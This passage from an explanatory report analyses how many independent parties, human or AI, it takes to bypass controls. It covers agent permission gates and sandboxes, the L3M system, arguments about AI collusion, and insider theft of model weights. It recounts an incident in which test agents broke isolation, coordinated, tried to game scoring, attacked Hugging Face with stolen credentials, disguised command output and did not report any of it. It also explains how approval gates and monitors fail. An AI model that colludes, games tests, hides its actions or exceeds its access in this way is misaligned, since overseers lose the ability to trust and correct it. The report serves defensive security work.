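| All four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Together the protections stopped 106 attacks. The sandbox stopped 27 of them, about a quarter, and it stopped three-quarters of the attacks that had got past everything else. Jing warns against crediting the four roles with what the sandbox did. We also can't tell from the experiment how much the division of roles contributed by itself, because the step from the simple gate to the four roles changed several features at once.

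The 7.7% also excludes openly dangerous operations, and the full arrangement with the sandbox still permitted 23% of those. All these figures count an action as permitted if the gate referred it to a person, on the assumption that an agent might approve its own request. The rates should be lower if an attentive person reviews the requests.

Jing calculated the 7.7% from a model of the sandbox's behavior, then ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, five (7.6%) had some effect. This close match is weaker support for the model than it appears, because the model had not predicted that any of those five would succeed. For example, it wrongly predicted that the sandbox would stop one of them from deleting a decoy file outside the permitted area. In a separate comparison of 88 attacks, 45 more ran with the real sandbox off than with it on.

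The full arrangement blocked six of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The gate had allowed all six, but the sandbox let the agent write in a smaller area than the gate did. Making the two areas match might prevent many of these blocked tasks without weakening the separation.

### Telling the model to ask first

Instead of building any of this, a company could instruct the agent to get approval before doing anything dangerous, but three AI models given that instruction still permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations in Jing's test. The models, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, each judged the same 150 cases five times. Astra never refused anything and treated the words "please execute this" as authorisation.

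That percentage probably overstates the failure rate, because Jing again counts a request for confirmation as permission. The models were instructed to ask, so some of the failures may be cases where a model did so and a person could then have stopped the operation. The count is fair for an agent running overnight with nobody to answer, if the software lets it continue without a reply.

The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting that should make answers most repeatable, a model gave the same answer all five times in only about 50% to 70% of cases, so an attacker whose request fails once can send it again. But the gate returns the same verdict every time unless its rules or records change.

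### Why an approval must match exactly and work only once

Bybit's executives approved a transfer on a web page while their devices signed a different one. An AI agent can likewise do something other than what someone approved, because it often writes a program, asks for permission to run it, and runs it some time later.

Jing's first design recorded a fingerprint of the request but not of the file that the request would run, so the agent could submit a harmless file for approval and change it afterwards. In two of seven trials with real files, this attack deleted a decoy that the system should have protected. Jing then made the gate fingerprint the file's exact bytes, and both the gate and the executor check that fingerprint again before the file ran. After that change, the attack failed in all seven trials. In the main benchmark, the executor's check raised the number of blocked approval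 attacks from 19 to 28 out of 31.

An approval also has to expire once it is used. If a supervisor approves one payment and the clerk can present that approval ten times, the clerk makes nine payments without a second party. An early version of Jing's system allowed this and blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval. It blocked all of them after approvals were made single-use. The executor records each use, so that a failure elsewhere in the system can't leave a used approval valid.

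Matching the bytes doesn't help an approver who can't understand them, as at Bybit. It also doesn't determine what a program will do if the program reads its instructions from somewhere else. For example, an approved script might delete every file named on a list that the agent can edit. L3M, by Eisenach and colleagues, addresses part of this problem by letting a person approve the file of instructions for building a program. The fingerprint covers that file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, so any edit cancels the approval. The agent also can't add anything when it runs the file.

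When eight programs wrote to the log at once, Jing's system silently lost 31% of the entries, so the auditor could not review them. Making the programs take turns fixed the problem. Jing found this fault and three others by running the system, after design reviews had missed them. One of the faults had looked like extra strictness because it made the system refuse actions it should have considered.

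Jing's paper is a single-author preprint that tested one Windows machine. It assumes the adversary can't change the gate, the rules or the log, so anyone who can edit the rules counts as an additional party. It also excludes collusion between agents, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company's AI planner and AI auditor might cover for each other.

### Separating reading from sending

Eisenach and colleagues at Amazon built L3M, a system for running many agents together. Jing divides a single action into stages, and L3M also separates powers that are dangerous in combination. A party that can write something may not authorise it, and a process that can read private data may not send data out. The rule about private data makes L3M especially relevant to keeping secrets.

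Suppose a company wants an agent to improve some private software using published research. A single agent with access to both the software and the internet could send all of the software to a stranger. In L3M, the company can give the software to a private agent that has no internet access, and give internet access to a researcher agent that can't see the software. The private agent sends the researcher a question, and the researcher sends back a summary.

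If every question is exactly k bytes long, each can carry at most 8k bits of information about the software, or 1,600 bits for a 200-byte question. The researcher has no other information about the software, so it can't reveal more than that however much it sends. This limit would hold even if an attacker controlled both agents, whereas a rule that two parties must agree fails once both are corrupt.

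The question's length has to be fixed, or it could carry information too. The same goes for the timing and number of questions, and for any file that both agents can see. L3M doesn't yet limit all these channels. Even a perfect limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A 200-byte question could hold only a tiny part of a large program, but it has room for six 32-byte encryption keys.

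Eisenach and colleagues use the same idea in reverse to keep planted instructions away from a privileged agent. A helper with no permissions reads the suspicious web page and may answer a question about it only with "yes", "no" or "unclear". A planted instruction might make the helper answer wrongly, but the helper can't pass a new command to the privileged agent, because each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits.

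Agents in L3M may start helpers. A new helper may receive all the permissions of its parent, the agent that starts it, but no more. No agent can grant permissions to itself. A person can give the helper more permissions later, and so can an agent higher up, such as the one that started the helper's parent. L3M checks an agent's grant against that agent's own permissions, so the helper may end up with more than its parent has.

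Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a language in which programmers can prove facts about their programs. They proved that many of the individual checks work but don't claim a proof for the system as a whole. L3M also allows a person to give one agent both the private software and unrestricted internet access. Its security depends on the Linux operating system, the compiler and the company that supplies the AI model. Unless the user runs the model privately, that company receives the text that the private agent works on, so it is one of the parties that could read the data without anyone else's help.

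Dividing powers also reduces how much work agents complete. Eisenach and colleagues tested their system, L3M, on 37 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Agents with a command line solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once, and agents without one solved 27.0%, about a third fewer. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent from Anthropic, solved 59.5% using the same AI model with every permission check turned off. The researchers attribute its lead to L3M's lack of tuning, which is plausible, since L3M also used far more text per solved task. The comparison between the two L3M versions is more useful for a company deciding whether its agents need a command line.

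### Whether the second party ever refuses

Counting the parties an action requires shows who could bring it about, but not how likely they are to do it. An agent with Full Access might never misuse it, and a user in an approval mode might approve everything. Chen and colleagues supplied the reviewers' decisions as inputs to their tests. They established what happens after a reviewer approves a request and whether anyone can act without the reviewer, but no reviewer had to judge a request.

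The second possibility is a real concern because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, people accept most permission requests from coding agents. Many of those requests are presumably harmless. But suppose a user has stopped reading them and approves 95%. An agent that asks for something harmful then gets it 95% of the time, and if it can ask twice, both requests are refused only once in 400 times. The threshold is still two parties, but the user's approval adds little protection.

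Asking people less often might make them pay more attention. In L3M, an AI reviewer with no tools looks at each risky command first. If it objects, the agent can choose a safer method, drop the command or argue back, and a person is asked only if the two still disagree. In tests on programming tasks, 2.4% of the reviewed commands went to a person. The agent switched to a safer tool for about 6% and withdrew another 2%. Review made little difference to how many tasks the agents solved, but it required roughly 85% more calls to AI models.

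Those agents were doing ordinary work, so the figures measure how often the reviewer interfered with that work, not how many harmful commands it would have caught. The reviewer also relies on a reason the agent writes, and the agent can leave out where data came from. Eisenach and colleagues treat review as an extra defence and rely on the permissions themselves to limit what agents can do.

To measure how much a second party protects against harmful actions, researchers would have to let agents attempt such actions, some of them influenced by planted text, and have real reviewers decide without knowing which requests were harmful. They would also have to vary the reviewer. Chen and colleagues count every reviewer as a full additional party, no matter how careless it is or how closely it resembles the agent. L3M normally uses a smaller model as the reviewer, but if the user hasn't set one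 up, the agent's own model reviews the agent's commands.

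## Whether several AI systems count as several independent parties

An AI reviewer adds little protection if whatever corrupts the agent usually corrupts the reviewer too. AI systems can fail together by cooperating on something that none of them is allowed to do, or by making the same mistake without communicating.

### Drexler's case for mixing different systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, took up the first danger in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He repeated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He considers AI systems that answer questions better than any person can. Nobody can be sure that such a system is honest, so people would have other systems check its answers. A familiar objection is that the checkers would collude with the system they were checking. Drexler argues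 that designers can make this difficult, and he lists conditions that help or hinder collusion:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| Only a few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| The plot survives when some refuse | One refusal ruins the plot |
| The systems have similar histories and goals | Their histories differ and their goals conflict |
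| Any system can send messages to any other | Messages pass only through a few narrow channels |
| They deal with one another repeatedly and see the results | Each makes a single decision and sees little of the others |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Suppose the hospital wants an AI system to propose changes to its archive's software. If the hospital followed the right-hand column, it would have models from two other suppliers look for flaws in each proposal, and would score those models by the flaws they found. These critics could not send messages to the proposer or to each other, and would start each job with no memory of the last one. Drexler thinks designers would want most of this anyway, because competing proposals and hostile critics improve the answers.

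The first two rows of the table have to be read together because, as with the hospital's pool of approvers, adding systems makes a plot harder only if each of them can ruin it. Authoritarian rulers seem to understand that a rebel has a better chance of finding enough allies in a large inner circle, since they often purge their circles to keep them small.

### The objection that clever systems will find a way

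Critics replied that if twenty systems much cleverer than people would all do better by cooperating, people should not count on being able to design a situation that stops them. The systems might find a strategy the designers had missed. They might not even need to exchange messages, if each could predict which of the others would cooperate in return and cooperate only with those.

Giving AI systems different goals doesn't necessarily prevent collusion. Suppose two systems each want control of the same resources, and each values getting everything at 1 and getting nothing at 0. If they expose each other and people switch both off, each gets 0. If they cooperate to escape human control and then toss a coin for the resources, each can expect 0.5, so both gain from colluding even though their goals conflict.

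The gain disappears only if their goals are exact opposites. Each would then value the other's victory at −1, and the coin toss would be worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, no better than being switched off. The critics doubted that anyone knows how to train two models to have such goals.

A designer could instead reward informing. If people promised to keep running whichever system informed first, and a system valued that at 0.6, it would do better by informing than by accepting the coin toss. But the system would have to believe the promise, and people may have nothing worth 0.6 to offer a system that wants everything.

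Drexler claims that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion, so a critic cannot refute him by describing one that fails. The critic would have to show that every arrangement fails, and Drexler had seen no explicit argument for that. He also expects that a system clever enough to infer that others exist would infer that some of them are hostile judges, which would make a plot look risky.

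He is right about the logic, but showing that some sets of AI systems resist collusion doesn't tell an operator whether their own set does. The critics granted that less capable systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted that such systems would be powerful enough to protect the world from stronger ones. That doubt matters less to a hospital that wants its access requests checked. The critics also worried that training AI systems to catch one another's deceptions gives them practice in thinking about deception.

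### What a second copy of a model lacks

Both sides argued mainly about systems that differ from one another, but companies often use several copies of one model because it is cheaper and simpler. A copy lacks much of what makes a second person useful as a check.

The hospital's engineer and approver have separate bank accounts, families and careers. If the engineer proposes a theft, the approver has to consider the risk of prison and might prefer to call the police. They also grew up in different places and learned their jobs from different people, so an argument that persuades one may sound absurd to the other. Two copies of an AI model, however, share the same training and learned parameters. They differ only in the instructions and information they receive and in the random choices made when generating text.

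Punishment is also hard to apply. A company can stop an agent's run, but the run would have ended anyway when the task was finished. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) attributes the difficulty to identity. A developer can easily copy, modify or restart an agent, so a penalty applied to one version may not carry over to the next.

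Drexler accepted that, for some purposes, a designer must treat several copies as one source of information. But he thought some restrictions would work even on copies. For instance, it would be hard for them to act at the same moment without a shared clock. An auditor can also rerun a copy from a saved state with slightly different inputs to see whether its account changes.

Dividing permissions also still works when the agents are copies of one model. A copy that has never received the hospital's key can't leak it, even if another copy has it. L3M, the Amazon system described earlier, could run its private agent and its researcher agent on the same model without changing the limit on how much information a question can carry. Copies are a problem mainly when one is supposed to judge what another does.

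### Making the same mistake without conspiring

Two copies of a model may both draw the wrong conclusion from the same misleading document, even if neither knows the other exists. Blocking communication between them would not prevent this. Using different models might, and researchers have measured how much the mistakes of different models differ.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a task in which models screened job applicants' résumés. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Errors tended to overlap more between models from the same supplier or with the same design. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when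 their suppliers and designs differed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) introduced a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. When models acted as judges, they gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. Both papers tested older models, so their figures may not hold for today's models, but the trend they found gives no reason to expect today's models to make more varied mistakes.

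To see what this does to the value of a reviewer, suppose an agent gets 10% of questions wrong, and each question has one right answer and three wrong ones. The hospital acts on an answer only if a second model gives the same one. If the second model also errs 10% of the time, on unrelated questions, and picks its wrong answers at random, the share of questions on which the hospital acts wrongly is

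0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.0033,

or about 0.33%. If the two models choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, as on the leaderboard, it rises to 0.6%. The damage is much greater if they also tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose the second model gets half of the agent's failed questions wrong. The share then becomes

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03,

or 3%. The reviewer is still worth having, because it reduces the errors from 10% to 3%. But a hospital that assumed independence would expect only a ninth as many.

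Only the 60% in that example was measured, and it doesn't matter when the reviewer can only approve or refuse a request, because there is only one wrong answer. Both models would wrongly approve 1% of the requests if their errors were independent, and 5% if the reviewer missed half of the agent's errors.

The hospital could measure the overlap in its own system by giving both models 200 harmful requests and recording which ones each model accepts. Suppose each model accepts 20 and rejects the other 90%. If the reviewer also accepts 12 of the 20 requests that the agent accepts, it catches only 40% of the requests that the hospital needs it to catch.

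Even that test would overstate how well the reviewer works against a deliberate attack. Anyone can pay for access to most commercial models. An attacker who knows which ones the hospital uses can try thousands of planted instructions on them in private and send only one that fools both.

AI systems can also cooperate without exchanging messages and without making a mistake. Idowu and colleagues describe simulations in which separate pricing programs learned, by trial and error, to keep their prices above the competitive level. Nobody had programmed them to collude, and they did not communicate. Each had learned how to respond to the others' prices. Drexler's advice to limit how often systems meet and how much they see of one another is aimed at this kind of cooperation.

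### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test that asks an agent to use a given software flaw to break into a program. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI studying what went wrong. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

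About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. There were 700 conspirators if counted by account, as is usual, but only two if counted by model and one if counted by supplier.

The agents also had a reason to want the same thing. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets can't be broken into using the given flaw, and many of the agents that began cheating had one of these impossible tasks. They wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scoring program in 97 of them and a wish to help the other agents in 21. An impossible task given to many copies of one model is a common cause, much like a flaw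 in many copies of one pump.

The situation had nearly all the conditions that make collusion easy in Drexler's table. The agents were alike, dealt with one another for days and could see what the others had done, and a few could carry on without the rest. The incident therefore doesn't refute his claim that a careful arrangement can prevent collusion. It does show how badly a design can fail if it relies on isolation alone, because none of the other safeguards he lists were in place when the isolation failed.

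Unlike human conspirators, these agents seldom had trouble trusting one another. They shared discoveries freely, even when this didn't help with their own tasks. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their chance of passing, because the results would help the others. One was asked to end its run early for this purpose, though it still had a very large budget left, and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. At least 19 had published keys for this by the end of 13 July.

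Each agent had its own task and expected its own score, which might have given the agents separate interests, but in practice this made little difference. One researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That might explain the result, but the investigators did not examine the training. If the training is the cause, a developer may be able to train agents to be warier of agents they don't know.

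### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the 1,200 agents never joined the attack, but this doesn't mean that all 500 refused. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main rush to join, over 90% quickly took part and at most 53 held back, so roughly 450 of the 500 were not active on the board at the time. Tens of thousands of other agents never appeared on the board, so what they would have done is unknown.

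The investigators describe one agent that declined outright, identifying the activity as malicious and writing that it should stay away. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. More often, an agent noted that the attack was outside its task and continued. One gave the reasons "task impossible, peers doing it", which resembles the effect of an obviously lying partner in the dice game.

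The agent that refused made no difference to the attack, because the others didn't need it. A refusal stopped something in only one of the cases the investigators describe in detail. An agent had gotten into an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents to consent or object. One objected that this would be social engineering, meaning manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that objected had earlier found the credentials that helped to start the attack. So one copy can sometimes stop another, at least when the copy that wants to act asks first and treats an objection as final.

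None of the agents alerted a person. The investigators searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents wrote that reporting wasn't their task, or that there was no user to tell. Others raised their concerns on the message board, so they were reporting the misconduct to the agents responsible for it. In the ACFE's survey, by contrast, tips exposed more frauds than any other method.

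If 1,200 people had each decided independently and none had reported the plot, a statistician could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 400 such people would report one. The same calculation means little for these 1,200 agents, because nearly all were copies of one model in the same predicament, which makes them closer to a single observation repeated many times. The agents also had no obvious way to reach a person, so the incident doesn't show what they would have done with a button for reporting misconduct. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test that.

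If a company used such agents as approvers and they all decided alike, requiring more approvals would add no protection. A copy instructed to look for misconduct might refuse far more often than the agents in July, which were trying to cheat on a test and had no instructions to review anything. But the reviewer's behaviour would then depend on its instructions, so the company would have to test those instructions rather than rely on the number of copies.

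The investigation ran into the same difficulty. The transcripts were too long to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to have them analysed by copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They checked what they could by hand and noticed no lies, but could not rule them out. OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details from the report, although the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions.

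### Borrowing measures against human collusion

Idowu and colleagues sort the ways human institutions fight collusion into five groups: penalties, rewards for informing, monitoring, rules that make collusion harder to arrange, and governance, which includes staff rotation and independent oversight. They then propose versions for AI agents, some based on experiments and others still only ideas.

Idowu and colleagues report that in simulations by Chica and colleagues (2024), pricing programs running competing platforms learned to keep prices high. The researchers added a penalty to the learning process whenever a platform charged more than the market average. Collusion fell sharply as the penalty grew, and almost vanished when it was large.

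A price above the average is easy to detect, but it is harder to tell when an AI reviewer has wrongly approved a request to read a medical record. To penalise wrong approvals, the hospital would have to identify them, and if it could do that reliably, it would hardly need the reviewer. Penalising the wrong behaviour could also discourage useful cooperation or teach agents to hide what they do.

Some experimental evidence also supports variety. According to Idowu and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues (2025) found that language-model agents colluded less when there were more of them and when they ran on different algorithms. This agrees with two rows of Drexler's table. It fits less well with the case of the 700 agents at Hugging Face, but those were nearly all the same model, and a few could act without the rest. Variety may also protect less against shared mistakes than against deliberate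 plots, because the best models' errors overlap so much.

Rewards for informing have worked well against companies. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 for fixing prices, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. A similar scheme for AI agents would give the first agent to report a plot a better score and penalise the others. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar proposed rule for pricing programs. It would protect the revenue of the first program to cut its price if the others tried to punish it.

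The scheme has several weaknesses when applied to agents that guard data. An agent might make false accusations to earn the reward, or two agents might take turns plotting and reporting. An agent may also have only its own account of events to offer, without the letters and invoices a human informant can hand over. And the reward may not influence copies that put the group's success ahead of their own, as some did in July.

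Idowu and colleagues propose rotation but give no test results for it. In a bank, rotation separates people who have come to trust each other. The agents in July cooperated with strangers as soon as they found them, so changing their partners every hour would probably have achieved little. Replacing them with fresh copies might not have worked either, because the agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. A company that rotates its agents would also have to clear any storage where one generation can leave messages for the next. Rotating between models from different suppliers would be a more serious obstacle to collusion, but this has not been tested.

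The case for separate oversight is stronger, though Idowu and colleagues again offer a principle and no experiment. They recommend that the team that trains agents to perform well should not also set the thresholds for detecting collusion. This separates duties between people, who do have different employers, careers and fears, so it doesn't require the agents to be independent of one another. It would fail if the overseers saw only what the agents chose to record, and in about 7% of the transcripts from July, an agent had made a command appear to do something it had not done. The investigators found only small tests of this technique, but an overseer would still need logs that the agents can't alter.

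Using agents from different organisations would give a company more independence than using different models under its own control, but it would give up some control. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent from those in which several organisations share a set of rules, and from open networks with no central authority. An organisation that governs every agent can inspect or stop any of them, while one that shares rules with others can do so only to its own agents and has to rely on the others to keep to the agreement. A hospital whose reviewing agent belonged to an outside firm would be harder to betray from within, but it could no longer open the reviewer's logs whenever it liked, and the outside firm would also be able to see the requests.

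## How many people it would take to steal or misuse an AI model

The secret most worth stealing from an AI developer is usually a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make the model work. A thief who copies them can run the model on other machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot disable the copy. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND, an American research institute, called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work.

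Insiders can also misuse a model without stealing it. They can run a version without its safeguards, alter its training so that it serves them, or read what users have typed. Each kind of misuse has its own collusion threshold, so a single employee may be able to carry out one kind at a company where another would take two people.

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get a key to its model service. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable. For about two weeks, it was open to them without the filters that block dangerous requests about biology. Nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the models without a copy,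 so a rule requiring two people to approve copying the weights would not have stopped them.

### Who can reach the weights and the data

To answer a request, a computer needs both the weights and the user's text in readable form. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for calculating on encrypted data are not yet practical for large AI models. Most parties who can get at one secret can therefore get at the other:

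| Party | How it might reach the weights | How it might reach users' data |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Copy them from storage, or write code that does | Change the software that handles conversations |
| Administrators | Give themselves or someone else access | The same |
| Executives | Order staff to grant and approve access | The same |
| Contractors | Seldom directly, though they may be able to use the model | Read the data their work involves |
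| Data-centre staff | Attach equipment to a machine that is running the model | The same |
| Cloud company | Use its control of the machines, and sometimes of the keys | The same |
| Chip makers | Vouch for a false enclave, with help from whoever runs the machine | The same |
| AI agents | Use whatever access their accounts have | The same |

An outsider can't tell from such a list how many people it would take to steal or misuse a developer's model, because that depends on which of these parties can act alone. But the list does show that a rule for researchers covers little of the risk.

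### What RAND recommends

After its 2024 report, RAND identified steps that AI companies could take immediately, including cutting the number of people authorised to access weights, running programmes to detect insider threats, and hiring outside teams to simulate attacks. The report set out five security levels. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading hacking organisations to the most capable states.

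RAND's current guidance for organisations that build AI systems is more basic. For the design phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends giving people only the access they need, tying access to roles and security clearances, and limiting who can start or change a training run. It also recommends multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone. None of these controls requires a second person's approval.

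Cutting the number of people with access can reduce the risk more than adding an approver. Suppose 2,500 people can each copy the weights alone, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year. The chance that at least one tries is about 22%. If the company requires two people to act together but leaves all 2,500 with access, the chance that at least two are willing is 2.6%. If it still lets people act alone but cuts the number with access to 75, the chance that at least one tries is 0.75%. Doing both lowers the risk to about 0.003%.

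### What developers say about two-person control

Anthropic has described a two-person rule for several years. It stated in *Frontier Model Security* that nobody had persistent access to its critical systems and that staff had to ask a coworker for temporary access. In October 2024 it published more detailed plans, which remain on the page that records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who wanted access to weights would need a hardware login device, a stated reason and another employee's approval. A second engineer would also have to review changes to production code, and researchers would get tools that let them work without touching the weights. Anthropic also planned to leave fake weights on its systems as bait, so that a thief who copied them might set off an alarm.

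These plans were non-binding, but in May 2025 Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* listed two-party authorisation among the company's security measures. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described a similar arrangement, in which access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person and expires after a set time.

Anthropic's 2025 measures also include limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes at ten gigabits a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second. The slower copy gives the company more time to catch the thief. To copy the weights faster, the thief may need help from someone who can raise the limit, which adds to the number of conspirators.

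Neither measure does much to protect a developer's research methods. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out that someone can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation or by letting someone else see a screen. A researcher who knows the technique can therefore leak it alone.

As with Google, outsiders can't tell whether it would really take two people to steal or misuse a developer's model, because developers don't publish who can approve a request, change the rules or bypass them.

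### Controls that would bind the chief executive

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and has revised it several times since. The version that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Its strictest advice on insiders is in the second group and applies once AI can replace a developer's whole research staff at a competitive cost or has dramatically sped up AI progress.

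Anthropic recommends that at that point, a developer should be able to argue that even a malicious insider with the highest access couldn't use the company's models to do much more catastrophic harm. The developer would probably need controls on every employee and contractor, "up to and including the company's CEO". Including the CEO matters because most two-person rules fail against an executive who can give orders to both people.

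Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a better argument against a pause than against requiring a second signature alongside the chief executive's, which would take little time. Dividing up a whole research organisation could slow a company much more. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes prototypes the company built to measure how much extreme security would slow its work. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

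By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, according to its October roadmap (Anthropic, 2026). The threat of discovery might deter an employee, but monitoring increases the number of conspirators needed only if it can stop an action before it finishes.

The policy also divides authority over decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve each report on the risks of Anthropic's models and decide whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the officer, who both work for Anthropic,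 need to approve it.

At least 200 employees receive the full risk reports. They have no veto, but they can object, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Many workplace frauds are discovered through tips, so these employees could be a stronger check than a third signature from management.

### The dispute over who counts as an insider

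A dispute about an earlier version of Anthropic's policy shows how much an estimate of the number of trusted people can depend on one word. In that version, Anthropic promised strong protection of its weights against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams and its own employees. In May 2025 it excluded "sophisticated insiders" from that promise, defining them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

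Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their data centres, and all three also develop their own AI models. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that "insider" in those commitments meant someone who worked for Anthropic, so the exclusion for insiders covered perhaps 50 to 100 people. Anthropic had therefore still promised to withstand spies working for a cloud company. The post argued that an executive at one of those companies could give such spies physical access to the machines, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise.

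A member of Anthropic's staff replied that the policy did not cover this threat, which implied that an insider could work for a partner company. The critic answered that the exclusion would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people if "insider" included everyone at the cloud companies who could get to the machines.

The staff member rejected that figure. They had been thinking of people *authorised* to access the weights, most of whom worked at Anthropic, and did not know why the policy referred to access to systems instead. But under that reading, a technician who can open a machine without being authorised to read the weights would not be a sophisticated insider, so Anthropic would have promised to protect the weights from that technician. The staff member believed that Anthropic did protect them, and the critic doubted it.

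The critic's reading fits the document better, because the policy's list of attackers mentions "internal employees". The staff member's reading matches how security engineers often use the word, to cover anyone with legitimate access. The two readings differ only in how many of the people able to steal the weights Anthropic had promised to guard against.

A technician who tried to steal the weights might not succeed. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro machines to give its operators no access to customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in that design. The critic replied that a skilled team with unlimited physical access could probably still get the weights. The hardware attacks of 2025 support the critic's view for Intel's and AMD's enclaves, but they did not target Nitro.

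People also disagreed about motive. The critic estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Someone else put the chance near zero, because executives would risk prison and the company would lose its customers' trust.

The 2026 policy relies less on lists of attackers and more on each developer making a convincing case that its models are safe. It mentions "malicious employees and other insiders", but doesn't make clear whether a cloud company's technician counts as an insider. That question may matter less as Anthropic builds its own data centres, because more of the technicians who can open the machines may then report to Anthropic. In October it added the physical security of these data centres to its goals.

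### Three parties who don't trust one another

Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and Anthropic have described a design that would make the size of the cloud company's staff matter much less. Their paper on *confidential inference*, which means running a model inside an enclave, starts with what three parties want. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from the cloud company and from users. Users want to hide their requests from the model's owner and the cloud company. The cloud company wants to show both of them that it can't see the weights or the requests.

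In the full version of the design:

1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud company.
2. The cloud company starts an enclave, which sends an attestation to the service that holds the key to the weights.
3. That service checks which software the enclave is running and sends back the key in a form that only the enclave can read.
4. The user's device checks an attestation too, and encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it.
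5. The enclave decrypts the weights and the request, runs the model, and returns an encrypted answer.

Whichever party writes the enclave's software could use it to betray the other two. For example, the model's owner could add code that copies requests, or the cloud company could add code that copies weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting all three parties inspect the source code and making the build *reproducible*, so that anyone who repeats it gets exactly the same program. Each party can then build its own copy and compare it with the one in use. A conspirator would have to hide any spying code from everyone who checks.

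Where the key is stored also affects how many people a theft needs:

| Where the key to the weights is | Who could use it without the enclave |
|---|---|
| The cloud company's key service | The cloud company, or anyone who can edit the access rules in the model owner's account |
| A machine that the model's owner controls | Whoever administers that machine |
| Inside the enclave | Nobody, if the hardware is sound and the software has no flaws |

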